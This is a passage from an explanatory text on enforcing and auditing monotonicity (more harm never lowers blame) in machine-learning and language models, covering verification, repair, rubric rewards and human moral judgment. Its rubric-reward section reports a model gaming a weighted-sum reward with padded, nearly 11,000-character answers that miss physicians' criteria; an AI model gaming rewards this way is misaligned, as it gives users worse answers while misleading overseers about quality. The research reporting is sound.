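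The violations in the two LightGBM models matter most to a developer who relies on enforcement. The constraints should have made them impossible, so the software or its settings were probably at fault. A proof that a method is monotonic does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it, so it is still worth testing a model that is monotonic by design.

The solver-based method checks a tree that copies the model, rather than the model itself. When the solver reports that no violation exists, it has proved that the tree is monotonic, which proves nothing about the model. The method missed nine non-monotonic models that random testing caught. All nine came from two data sets on which the models were very inaccurate, and the trees apparently copied them badly.

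### Proving that there is no violation

An auditor who has the model's parameters can sometimes prove that the model satisfies the norm. In a network with ReLU activations, each neuron is either on and passes its sum along, or off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function with a fixed slope in each input. Because the whole network is continuous, it satisfies the norm exactly when none of these slopes has the wrong sign.

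The small blame network from earlier, with the weight that broke the norm, has two neurons:

score = 0.2 + 0.1 × ReLU(0.3z − 0.2e) − 0.1 × ReLU(0.1z + 0.1e − 1),

where z is the victim's days in hospital and e the driver's years of experience. There are four possible combinations:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Change in score per extra day in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | 0.03 |
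| On | On | 0.02 |
| Off | On | −0.01 |

The last row is a violation if any case belongs to it. The first neuron is off when z < 2e/3, and the second is on when z + e > 10. A driver with 20 years' experience meets both conditions for any stay of up to 13 days. For drivers with at most six years' experience, the first neuron is off only if z is below 4, so z + e cannot exceed 10. The network therefore provably satisfies the norm for these drivers and breaks it for others, so a certificate is meaningful only with the range it covers.

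With 100 neurons there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to list. Liu and colleagues turn the search into an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For neuron i, let tᵢ be its sum before the ReLU, which lies between lᵢ and uᵢ in the range to be checked. Let vᵢ be the weight it puts on harm and aᵢ its own weight in the score. The variable sᵢ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The solver then has to

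minimize Σ aᵢvᵢsᵢ, subject to lᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ tᵢ ≤ uᵢsᵢ for every i.

The sum is the slope in harm. The condition forces tᵢ to be at least 0 when sᵢ is 1 and at most 0 when sᵢ is 0, so the solver considers only combinations that some real input produces. If the minimum is not negative, the norm holds throughout the range. The solver can stop once it proves that the minimum is not negative, even if it hasn't found the exact value.

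For a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, this took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Deep networks are much harder to check because their slope depends on products of the on/off variables, one for every path through the layers. A network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each has 8,000 such paths, and Liu and colleagues expected that solvers could not check it within an hour. They therefore divide a deep network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. If every block is monotonic, so is the network. But a network can be monotonic even if some of its blocks are not, so failing this check does not prove a violation.

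In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) search directly for a pair of cases that violates monotonicity. They give a solver the network as logical rules and ask for the pair with the largest violation. An auditor can then see how bad the worst violation is, which the sign of a slope does not show. On a network that predicts the fuel consumption of cars, the search took 48 minutes for a single input.

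Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, instead visit the linear regions one by one. Their algorithm starts in the region that contains a given case, finds which neurons can switch at its borders, crosses each border and repeats this until no new region is left. It checks the sign of the slope in every region and so maps where the norm fails. Most on-off combinations of neurons never occur. A network with two inputs and 20 neurons had 91 regions in the square they examined, compared with 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. The worst case is still exponential in the number of neurons. Xu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, but to check other properties, and in some cases it visited around 10,000 regions before finding a failure.

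These run times are from 2020 and 2021, and general-purpose verifiers have improved since. One of the best known, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and handles far larger networks, but its usual task is local, such as proving that no small change to one image alters its label. Monotonicity is a claim about the whole input range, which Liu and colleagues already considered the harder problem. An auditor can put it into a form that such verifiers accept by joining two copies of the model into one network that computes

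f(x, z + d) − f(x, z)

and asking whether the result can be negative for any d ≥ 0. At d = 0 the difference is exactly zero, so even slightly loose bounds leave the question open near that point, and the auditor may have to tolerate violations below some small size. More recently, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* still described solver-based checks as scaling poorly to deep networks. For a language model with billions of parameters, an auditor has to rely on sampling and searching.

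### Using failed checks to repair the model

When a check finds a violation, the developer can use it to improve the model. Liu and colleagues train with a penalty on slopes in the wrong direction, then run the verifier. If the proof fails, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. At each step they compute the penalty at 1,024 new random points from the whole input range, which cover sparse regions better than the training cases would. They also penalize slopes that are only barely positive, because otherwise the verifier kept finding a minimum slope slightly below zero.

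The finished network has the same guarantee as one that is monotonic by design, at least within the range the verifier covered. Its weights are also less restricted. In one certified network, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from the constrained inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, which is impossible if all weights are non-negative. But the guarantee holds only for the verified parameters, so retraining requires a new proof.

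Sivaraman and colleagues add the violations to the training data. For each training case, the solver finds the worst violating partner with more of the constrained input and the worst with less. In regression tasks, all three cases then get the average of their predictions as a new label. In classification tasks, the partners take the label of the training case. After retraining, violations on test data fell by 62% on average. Prediction error fell too, most clearly for Boston house prices, where the mean squared error went from 14.4 to 11.7 with crime as the constrained input. The relabelling calls for some caution in a moral classifier trained by regression, because it replaces a person's judgement of the training case with an average of the model's own scores.

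Since some violations remain after retraining, Sivaraman and colleagues also correct the output at prediction time. Before returning a score for a case with harm z, the system looks for the highest score that the network gives to any otherwise identical case with no more harm:

corrected score = max f(x, z′) over all z′ ≤ z.

They call this the *upper envelope*. More harm only adds candidates to the list, so the maximum cannot fall, whatever the network has learned. The *lower envelope* takes the lowest score among cases with at least as much harm. Applied to the earlier blame ratings for injuring one to four people, the two give different results from pooling:

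| | 1 victim | 2 victims | 3 victims | 4 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Upper envelope | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Lower envelope | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Pooling | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Sivaraman and colleagues choose the envelope that fits the training data better. For a blame score, there is also a moral reason to prefer one. The upper envelope never lowers anyone's blame, while the lower envelope never raises it, so a court that wants to give defendants the benefit of the doubt would choose the lower one. A single bad score can distort either envelope. If the network mistakenly gave 9.0 for one victim, the upper envelope would give 9.0 to all four cases.

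When several inputs are constrained, the search has to vary them jointly. Suppose a network wrongly gives 0.9 to a case with neither serious harm nor clear intent, and 0.1 to the other three combinations. Searching along one input at a time raises the two mixed cases to 0.9. But the worst case, with both serious harm and clear intent, stays at 0.1, because changing only one of its inputs leads to a mixed case, which the network scored 0.1. A joint search can change both inputs at once, so it also reaches the case with neither and returns 0.9.

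The envelope had little effect on accuracy, which stayed at 85% for heart disease and 84% for income. It is much faster than a full proof because one of the two cases being compared is already fixed. On the fuel data it added a few seconds, while the search over all pairs took 48 minutes. The time grows with the size of the network. No solver is needed when the constrained inputs are small counts. With four kinds of conviction, each counted from 0 to 10, the system can score every combination up to the defendant's own, at most 14,641 of them, even if the model is a black box.

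### What else becomes easy to check

If a model is known to be monotonic, an auditor can prove other things about it with very few queries. Suppose a court wants to be sure that no driver who was at most 10 km/h over the limit, and whose victim spent at most three days in hospital, gets a blame score above 0.5. If the score never falls as either input rises, the case with exactly 10 km/h and three days has the highest score in this range, so the auditor needs to query only that case. The case with zero for both has the lowest score. With 20 inputs, such a range is a box with about a million corners, but the highest and lowest scores are still at two known corners. In an unconstrained model, they may not be at corners.

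The same two corners limit how much the score can vary inside a box. If blame rises by no more than 0.1 between the ends of each ten-day band of hospital stays, it cannot jump by more than 0.1 inside one.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* applies this idea to systems that change over time, such as motorway traffic or a power grid. These systems are monotonic, meaning that a higher state or input now never leads to a lower state at the next step. The aim is to prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state, such as too many cars on one stretch of road. The proof uses a *barrier certificate*, a function whose value is below a threshold for every starting state and above it for every unsafe state. As the system runs, this value can never rise from below the threshold to above it.

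Checking this normally means checking infinitely many states. If the certificate is also monotonic, we can divide the states into boxes and check only their corners. The certificate must be low at the top corner of every starting box and high at the bottom corner of every unsafe box. The remaining condition, in its simplest form, is that if the certificate is below the threshold at a box's bottom corner, it must also be below the threshold one step after the system leaves the top corner. The paper proves that whenever a certificate exists, a monotonic one does too, provided that any state higher than an unsafe one is also unsafe.

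| System | Variables | Queries to the simulator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal populations | 2 | 9 | 5 seconds |
| Animal populations | 100 | 107 | 10 seconds |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

A solver-based tool that did not use monotonicity needed 48 seconds for two populations and did not finish within 12 hours for three. Architecture also mattered. On two large tests, neither a network with non-negative weights nor a classical min-max network produced a certificate within 12 hours. The paper's own monotonic design took one minute and nine minutes on the same tests. Still, a traffic example with only two variables needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate looked one step ahead.

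The paper assumes that each system is monotonic, based on its physics, and does not test this, so the certificates are worthless if the assumption is wrong. A classifier that is monotonic by design meets the corresponding assumption unless its software is faulty. But the shortcut works only for the constrained inputs. In the court's example, one query is enough for a driver with a given number of years' experience. If experience is unconstrained, the auditor has to repeat the query for every possible value, and with many unconstrained inputs the search becomes as hard as it was without the shortcut.

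## Can the norm be enforced when the input is text?

Every method described so far needs a numeric input that can be increased, and a written account doesn't have one. The formula compares f(x, z) with f(x, z + d), but there is no z in a sentence like "The driver glanced at his phone and hit a cyclist, who still can't use her left hand." Before anyone can enforce the norm on text, someone has to supply an order, which is a way of deciding which of two texts describes more harm and whether they are otherwise alike.

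Any such order will have gaps. Most people would say a broken wrist is less serious than paralysis, but few could say whether it is worse than losing a year's wages. The norm applies only to pairs of texts that the order ranks.

### A monotonic head on extracted features

A language model can read the story and fill in a short form that records the severity of the harm from 0 to 5, the number of victims, and whether the act was intentional (1 or 0). A *monotonic head*, a final scoring layer that is monotonic in these features, then turns the form into a score. Any architecture that guarantees monotonicity will work, such as a network with non-negative weights, but the guarantee doesn't cover how the language model reads the story and fills in the form.

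Suppose the head computes

blame = 0.10 + 0.08 × severity + 0.05 × victims + 0.30 × intent.

Two equally careless drivers each injure one cyclist. The first cyclist breaks a wrist, and the narrator dwells on the blood and the screaming. The second never walks again, which the narrator mentions in one flat sentence. The extractor reacts to the tone:

| Story | Actual severity | Extracted severity | Blame from actual severity | Blame from extracted severity |
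|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist, told vividly | 2 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Paralysis, told flatly | 5 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

A verifier would certify this head as monotonic, and rightly. The whole system still gives the driver who did more harm the lower score.

Random errors in the extractor matter mainly when two stories are close in severity. If each extracted severity has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.7, the extractor puts two stories in the wrong order about 16% of the time when they are one point apart, 2% when they are two points apart and 0.1% when they are three points apart. The head preserves the extractor's order, so it adds no further violations, whereas an unconstrained final layer could.

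Systematic errors are more serious, because averaging several readings of the story doesn't remove them. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models to estimate the value of an object that appears in the background of a good or bad act. In one sentence, a nurse wears a watch while the narrator donates a kidney. In another, a clock stands on display while the narrator sells fake cancer medicine. The objects' real prices were almost unrelated to the morality of the acts, but many models rated objects as worth less when the act was wrong. The correlation between a model's moral and economic ratings was 0.73 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano. An extractor with this flaw could understate the value of stolen or damaged property when the conduct was worst.

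Separate features can also be hard to obtain. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) had a language model rate the severity of 135 everyday dilemmas, defined as what is at stake for the people involved, regardless of who is at fault. An earlier version of the rating form also asked about features such as reversibility and how unevenly the harm was spread, but the researchers dropped these questions because the answers mostly rose and fell with severity. When two features nearly always move together, few cases differ in only one of them, so a head can hardly learn how much each should count.

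To keep the guarantee, the head must receive no information about the harm except through the constrained features. Adding an unconstrained embedding of the text, a long list of numbers in which a language model summarizes a passage, would undo most of the guarantee. Any edit that makes the injury worse also changes the embedding, so the two versions of the story never match on the unconstrained inputs. The victim's hospital bill caused the same problem in a model with ordinary inputs, but a developer could remove the bill.

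### A harm classifier built this way

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a classifier that decides whether a request to a chatbot would be harmful to answer. A language model lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It labels every effect with a likelihood (low, medium or high), an extent (minor, significant, substantial or major) and whether it would be immediate. A separate formula adds up the effects:

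harmfulness = Σ γ × w(action) × w(likelihood) × w(extent) × w(immediacy),

where γ discounts delayed and beneficial effects, and benefits enter with a minus sign. The formula has 28 adjustable weights, which Li and colleagues fitted to 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests while keeping every weight between 0 and 1.

This design is meant to let people read and adjust the weights, but it also makes the score monotonic in the extent of a harm. Each weight for extent compares one level with the next one up, such as minor with significant or significant with substantial. Because these relative weights are at most 1, a lower level can never count for more than the level above it, whatever the training data.

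The fitted weights satisfy the norm almost trivially. Minor harms count for practically nothing, and the other three levels all count the same, so moving a harm from significant to major leaves the score unchanged. The constraint also doesn't cover the relative weight of different kinds of harm. Defamation received the highest weight of all 16 categories, above harm to children. Ensuring that harm to children counts for at least as much as defamation would require an additional pairwise constraint. The fitted order isn't necessarily a moral judgement, because a category for which the language model lists many effects can contribute a lot to the score even with a small weight.

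The score also depends on how long the list is, because every additional harm raises the score. The models that produced the training data listed more than ten affected parties per request on average, with three to ten actions for each party and three to seven effects for each action. If the extractor lists forty harms for a bad request and thirty for a worse one, the formula can easily rank them in the wrong order.

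On public benchmarks, SafetyAnalyst had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed harmful requests and false alarms, of 81.2%, compared with 71.7% for the best specialized classifier and 81.6% for GPT-4. SafetyAnalyst was evidently competitive despite its structure, but it was slow, taking 6.1 seconds per request against 0.2 for the best specialized classifier. Li and colleagues also asked 126 people whether they agreed with the extracted features. They usually did, though agreement varied considerably between people. The benchmark scores do not measure how often the extractor puts two harms in the wrong order.

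### Rubrics as rewards

Developers also turn text into ordered features when they train language models to write better answers. They write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a second language model, the judge, checks which criteria each answer meets. Training then rewards answers that score well. The rubric orders answers by merit, so the norm becomes that meeting one more criterion must never lower the reward.

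Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of combining the criteria. The first is a weighted sum,

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not. They set the weights to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Since no weight is negative, the reward is monotonic in every criterion. In the second method, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Nothing prevents that judge from giving a lower rating to an answer that meets one more criterion.

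The method without a guarantee trained better models overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle, and they leave the choice to the developer. A judge that sees all the criteria at once can give less weight to one that hardly matters in a particular case, which a fixed sum can't do.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more serious problem with weighted sums. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. They measured its coverage (the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training) and its appropriateness (the score on physician-written criteria not used in training), both on a scale from 0 to 100.

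| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups of criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model had learned to collect easy points. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The researchers also edited answers from the untrained model and recalculated the reward. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

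The weighted sum satisfied monotonicity. Meeting each extra criterion raised the reward, as the norm allows, and meeting enough minor criteria made up for missing the essential one. For example, a rubric might have one essential criterion with weight 1.0 and four optional criteria with weight 0.3 each. An answer that tells the parents to go to hospital but meets no other criterion scores 1.0/2.2, or 0.45. An answer that meets all four optional criteria but omits this advice scores 1.2/2.2, or 0.55.

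The model in the last row of the table trained on a reward that counts a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them and does not trigger the group's failure clause, such as one about delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria alone, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Even with the full method, the model scored well below its starting point on the physicians' criteria, though it covered more of the detailed rubric.

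Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* by using a gate. If an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its whole reward is zero. In the hospital example, the second answer would get 0 and the first would keep its 0.45. Gates and groups are also monotonic, since meeting one more criterion can open a gate or complete a group but can never close a gate or make a group incomplete. Monotonicity therefore can't help a developer choose between these rules. The choice depends on the separate moral question of whether a large amount of one good should make up for the lack of another.

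### When equal weights are not equal

Pairwise norms are harder to enforce through a judge, because a criterion's effective weight differs from its weight in the formula. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *gain* as the judge's average score when the criterion is met minus the average when it is not. A criterion with weight w and gain Δ has an effective weight of w × Δ.

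Suppose a rubric for criminal records gives felonies a weight of 1.0 and misdemeanours 0.7. The judge's felony score rises by only 0.5 when the record contains a felony, while its misdemeanour score rises by 0.9 when the record contains a misdemeanour. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding rise gives effective weights of 0.50 and 0.63, so a misdemeanour counts for more than a felony, although the formula appears to guarantee the opposite.

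In Fan and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B as the judge, the total score ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favoured the answer that truly met more criteria, and 86.4% when they favoured the other answer. Rescaling the scores to make all gains equal reduced the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even with the true labels available for the rescaling. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the random error in that criterion's score. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the share to 77.2%.

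Fan and colleagues acknowledge that no rule for combining the judge's scores can guarantee the right order, because the scores alone aren't enough to determine which criteria an answer really meets. Yu and colleagues found that their own judge, after special training, scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it scored every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of answers. If errors in different answers are independent, the judge scores both answers in a pair without error only 76% of the time. Many errors will be too small to reverse the order, but an exact guarantee in the formula still provides much less certainty about the text.

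For criteria with a definite answer, Yu and colleagues have the language model extract a value, such as a time or a number, and use ordinary software to make the comparison. They also hide the correct value from the model so that the model cannot copy it. A developer of a blame classifier could do the same with the number of victims or days in hospital, but severity and intent would still need a judgement.

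### Monotonic layers inside a language model

*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) puts the constraint inside the language model itself, but only in the feed-forward layers. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, h. It alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which transform each word's numbers separately.

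The order comes from a fixed matrix A. Each of its rows picks out a direction in the model's internal representations, for example one along which texts about more severe situations tend to lie. A developer can find such directions by training simple classifiers on pairs of prompts whose order is known. The product Ah then gives the position of h along each direction, which Cooper and colleagues call its semantic coordinates. The new feed-forward layer is

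F(h) = h + A†g(Ah),

where A† is a matrix chosen so that AA† is the identity, and g is a small network with non-negative weights. Multiplying both sides by A gives

AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah).

If h′ is at least as high as h in every semantic coordinate, then Ah′ ≥ Ah and, because g is monotonic, g(Ah′) ≥ g(Ah). Raising a severity coordinate in the input to such a layer therefore cannot lower any coordinate of its output.

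Cooper and colleagues make clear that the model as a whole is not monotonic. They leave attention unconstrained so that the model can handle words like "not", which should reverse a meaning. Normalization, which rescales each list of numbers to a standard size, is also unconstrained and can reverse an order by itself. For example, if the only two numbers are severity and intent, one story might have (2, 1) and another (3, 4). The second is higher in both, but dividing each list by its Euclidean length gives (0.89, 0.45) and (0.60, 0.80), so the second story now has the lower severity.

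The extractor problem also arises here, because the guarantee applies only to the severity coordinate, which may not match the severity of the events in the story. Cho and colleagues found that the internal directions for moral, grammatical and economic value lie close together in almost all the models they examined. A direction found by contrasting severe and mild prompts may likewise reflect some other difference between them.

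Cooper and colleagues tested the design on T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, and trained it to summarize news articles. They compared it with the same model trained without the constraint.

| Measure | Without constraint | With monotonic layers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (overlap with reference summaries) | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Successful attacks | 63% | 19% |
| Average increase in the model's error under attack | 16.2% | 5.2% |

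The HotFlip attack replaces up to five words or word parts in the article with ones chosen to increase the model's error. An attack counts as successful if the error grows by more than 10%. Against the standard pretrained T5-small, without Cooper and colleagues' additional training, 69% of attacks succeeded.

These experiments measured robustness. They did not test whether a moral verdict becomes harsher as the described harm grows, although Cooper and colleagues mention severity as one motivation for the design. The evidence on robustness is also incomplete. HotFlip chooses its replacements using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in each input would affect the error. Cooper and colleagues explain the improvement by suggesting that monotonic layers can weaken these gradients. That would make the most damaging replacements harder for HotFlip to find, but they may still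 exist. The other attack in the study searched for one short phrase that would disrupt every article. It increased the error by less than 1% in all the models, which is too little to show whether the monotonic ones are more robust.

### Auditing with pairs of stories

An auditor can test any of these systems from the outside by writing two versions of a story that differ only in the harm. If the cyclist spends two days in hospital in one version and nine days in the other, the nine-day version must not get a lower blame score. This test covers the extractor and the head together, and it also works for a chatbot with no monotonic parts.

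Pairs of texts that differ only in harm are hard to write because a difference in harm can imply other differences. A reader who learns that the cyclist spent nine days in hospital may infer that the car was going faster, and a language model may do the same. Stating the speed in both versions helps, but no story can state everything. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with adding supposedly irrelevant details to moral questions. It describes checking the details by hand but concludes that moral irrelevance is too subjective and dependent on context to confirm for every purpose. An auditor should have several people read each pair and discard the pairs on which they disagree.

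The verdicts are also unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 everyday conflicts from Reddit, changing the wording or the instructions but not the conflict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gave nine models similar conflicts and changed either the language of the story or the language the model reasoned in. The last two rows of the table give that study's lowest and highest figures for any model.

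| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence or altering a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Asking for free advice instead of a fixed verdict | 55.0% |
| Switching the language of the story | 12–28% |
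| Switching the language of the reasoning | 12–32% |

When the first study's models judged the same unaltered story three times, they gave at least one different verdict in 8.3% of cases on average, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. The study concludes that the effect of trivial edits lies within this noise, but the 7.5% figure for those edits comes from a single comparison, and three runs have more chances to disagree. If inconsistent runs produce only two different verdicts per story, two runs would disagree in about 5.5% of cases, so trivial edits probably do have a small effect. An auditor should therefore measure the noise in the same way as the effect of harm, using control pairs in which an edit of the same length leaves the harm unchanged.

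Instability also varies with the original verdict. Changes to the story reversed 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party, but 54% of those that blamed no one. Even among models that reason at length before answering, changes to the instructions altered 19.4% of verdicts.

Noise of this size can produce apparent violations in a model that has none. Suppose a model blames the driver 90% of the time in both versions of every story. If the auditor asks once about each version, the model will blame the driver in the milder version and excuse the driver in the worse one in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of pairs. In 1,000 pairs, the auditor would find about 90 apparent violations and about 90 changes in the opposite direction. Comparing the two counts would show that harm has no overall effect.

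A model could still violate the norm in some stories and follow it in others. To check a single story, the auditor has to compare the probability of blame in each version. Some providers let users see the probability of each possible answer, in which case one query per version may be enough. Otherwise the auditor must repeat the question about 680 times per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. Asking for a blame score from 0 to 100 takes fewer queries, if the model uses the scale consistently.

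The two versions must also contain the same opinions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) added endorsements from experts or a majority, without any reasons, to factual and moral questions. On moral questions, strong endorsements of the wrong answer made the models abandon a correct one 37.1% of the time, and endorsements of the right answer made them correct a wrong one 36.8% of the time. On factual questions, helpful endorsements had more influence than misleading ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models can't tell good moral advice from bad, but before any endorsement the models chose the benchmark's answer to the moral questions only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. If the labels were unrelated to the models' own judgments, the two rates would be about equal anyway. For an auditor, it matters more that one sentence about what other people think can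 change over a third of moral verdicts.

### What tests of harm have found so far

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added explicit consequences to moral dilemmas and compared how the judgments of models and people changed. Where people responded strongly to severe harm, most models shifted in the same direction, but some larger commercial models shifted much further. In a dilemma about banning a controversial social media user to prevent harm, people shifted moderately while some models reversed their preference. A monotonicity audit would not flag such a reversal, because the norm does not limit how much a verdict may change.

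In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of how models respond to the number of victims. They gave six models dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others. They held the characters' other attributes fixed and varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1. With text input, most models became more likely to act as the ratio improved. For LLaMA-3.2-90B, the probability of acting rose from about 0.1 to 0.6.

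That result is encouraging but indirect. Yang and colleagues measured willingness to act rather than blame, and they averaged over many dilemmas. The norm applies to each case, and an average curve can rise steadily even if the order is wrong in some dilemmas.

The same models often stopped responding to the numbers when they received the dilemma as text in an image, even though they could read it accurately. LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted almost every time, whether this would save ten people for each one lost or the reverse. Like the lattice that ignored the LSAT score, LLaVA would do almost perfectly in an audit that only counted violations. The auditor therefore also has to report how far the score moves between the mildest and the worst version of each story.

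## Is it true that more harm never lowers culpability?

The driver examples rely on the assumption that more harm never lowers blame. But "harm" can mean the harm a person intended, risked or caused, and these often differ. A runner who sprinkles hazelnuts on a rival's salad, wrongly believing the rival is fatally allergic to them, intends a death but causes no harm and risks almost none. A driver who reads messages while speeding past a school risks several deaths but intends none and may cause none. A careful driver whose tyre bursts may kill a child without having intended or carelessly risked any harm. If a data set has a single "harm" column, the runner ranks highest if the column records intended harm, the speeding driver if it records risked harm, and the careful driver if it records caused harm.

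The score can also measure wrongness, blame, punishment or culpability. Wrongness is a property of an act, blame is directed at a person, and punishment is imposed on that person by an institution. Culpability is the degree to which somebody deserves blame. A paper from the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for courts in England and Wales, ranks culpability from deliberate acts through recklessness and negligence down to little or none. It lists harm "caused, risked and/or intended" separately. A court can therefore punish an offender more because of the harm done without thinking them more culpable.

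Hardly anyone would dispute the norm for harm that a person intended or knowingly risked. For example, someone who tries to kill is more culpable than someone who tries to bruise. Most disputes are about the harm caused, which is also what data sets usually record.

### How people judge crimes with more victims

People can judge a crime less harshly when it has more victims, even though most would say that defrauding 30 clients is worse than defrauding 3. In *The Scope-Severity Paradox*, Nordgren and McDonnell (2011) had sixty participants each read about a dishonest financial adviser with either 3 or 30 victims. Those who read about 3 victims rated the crime as more serious, recommended a longer prison sentence, and used about three more traits to describe one of the victims. Nordgren and McDonnell concluded that people picture a few victims more vividly than a crowd and respond more strongly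 to them.

The second experiment concerned a company whose tainted food had made people ill. Some participants also saw a photograph of one victim, with her name and occupation. They judged the company more harshly, and the reversal disappeared. But they still recommended about the same punishment however many people the company had harmed, according to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*, a blog account of the research.

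Nordgren and McDonnell then looked at American jury verdicts from 2000 to 2009 against defendants who had negligently exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. Juries awarded less when more people had been harmed. The Kellogg School of Management's press release on the study, *The ‘scope-severity paradox’*, gives 133 cases and refers to total damages, while Cognition and Culture's summary gives 136 and refers to punitive damages. Punitive damages are the better measure of condemnation because they are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

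The jury data are weak evidence about how people judge harm, because the cases differed in much more than the number of victims. According to the British trade union federation TUC, the science writer Ben Goldacre suggested that cases with many victims may involve larger companies with better lawyers and less obvious lines of responsibility. Companies may also settle the worst cases before a jury decides them. The first experiment held the story constant but had only about 30 people per group. At that size, a difference has to reach roughly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so small studies that find an effect often exaggerate it.

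Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016), in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, found a similar reversal with new stories. In the first, a dentist goes fishing and postpones the appointments of one, three or ten patients who are in pain. Each of the 127 participants read one version, then rated how guilty he was of the patients' suffering and how much they supported suspending his licence and suing him (combined as "sanctions" in the table). They also named the smallest fair compensation for each patient, and the last column shows that amount multiplied by the number of patients.

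| Patients | Support for sanctions | Dentist's guilt | Compensation per patient | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.72 | 7.00 | $2,562 | $2,562 |
| 3 | 3.23 | 7.25 | $981 | $2,943 |
| 10 | 4.15 | 7.20 | $1,444 | $14,444 |

Support for sanctions fell sharply between one patient and three, and the small rise between three and ten could have been due to chance. Ratings of guilt, the closest of the four measures to culpability, barely changed. The total the dentist would owe rose with each increase in the number of patients. Whether the same people followed the norm therefore depended on the question.

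Konis and colleagues themselves raise an objection to this experiment. A dentist with one patient could have treated that patient and still gone fishing, whereas a dentist with ten would have had to give up the trip. The first dentist could have avoided the harm more easily, which could justify judging that dentist more harshly.

Their next experiment removed this difference. A financial adviser ignores a warning and leaves work early, and each affected client loses $2,500. The 91 participants gave an average rating of 6.34 when there was one client, 5.55 when there were five unrelated clients, and 5.91 when the five had a joint plan. But this rating combined the adviser's guilt with how hurt each client was and how far he had broken their trust. Someone can think each of five clients suffers a little less than a single client would and still think the adviser did more harm in total.

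In the last experiment, the 81 participants were victims themselves. They received false feedback on a test and were then told either that everyone had received it or that the researchers had chosen them because of their personality scores. Those who believed they had been singled out rated the deception as more immoral (2.87 versus 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 5). But being singled out for one's personality is an additional wrong, so the two groups differed in more than the number of victims. The main results of the last two experiments were also barely significant, with p-values of 0.048 and 0.047.

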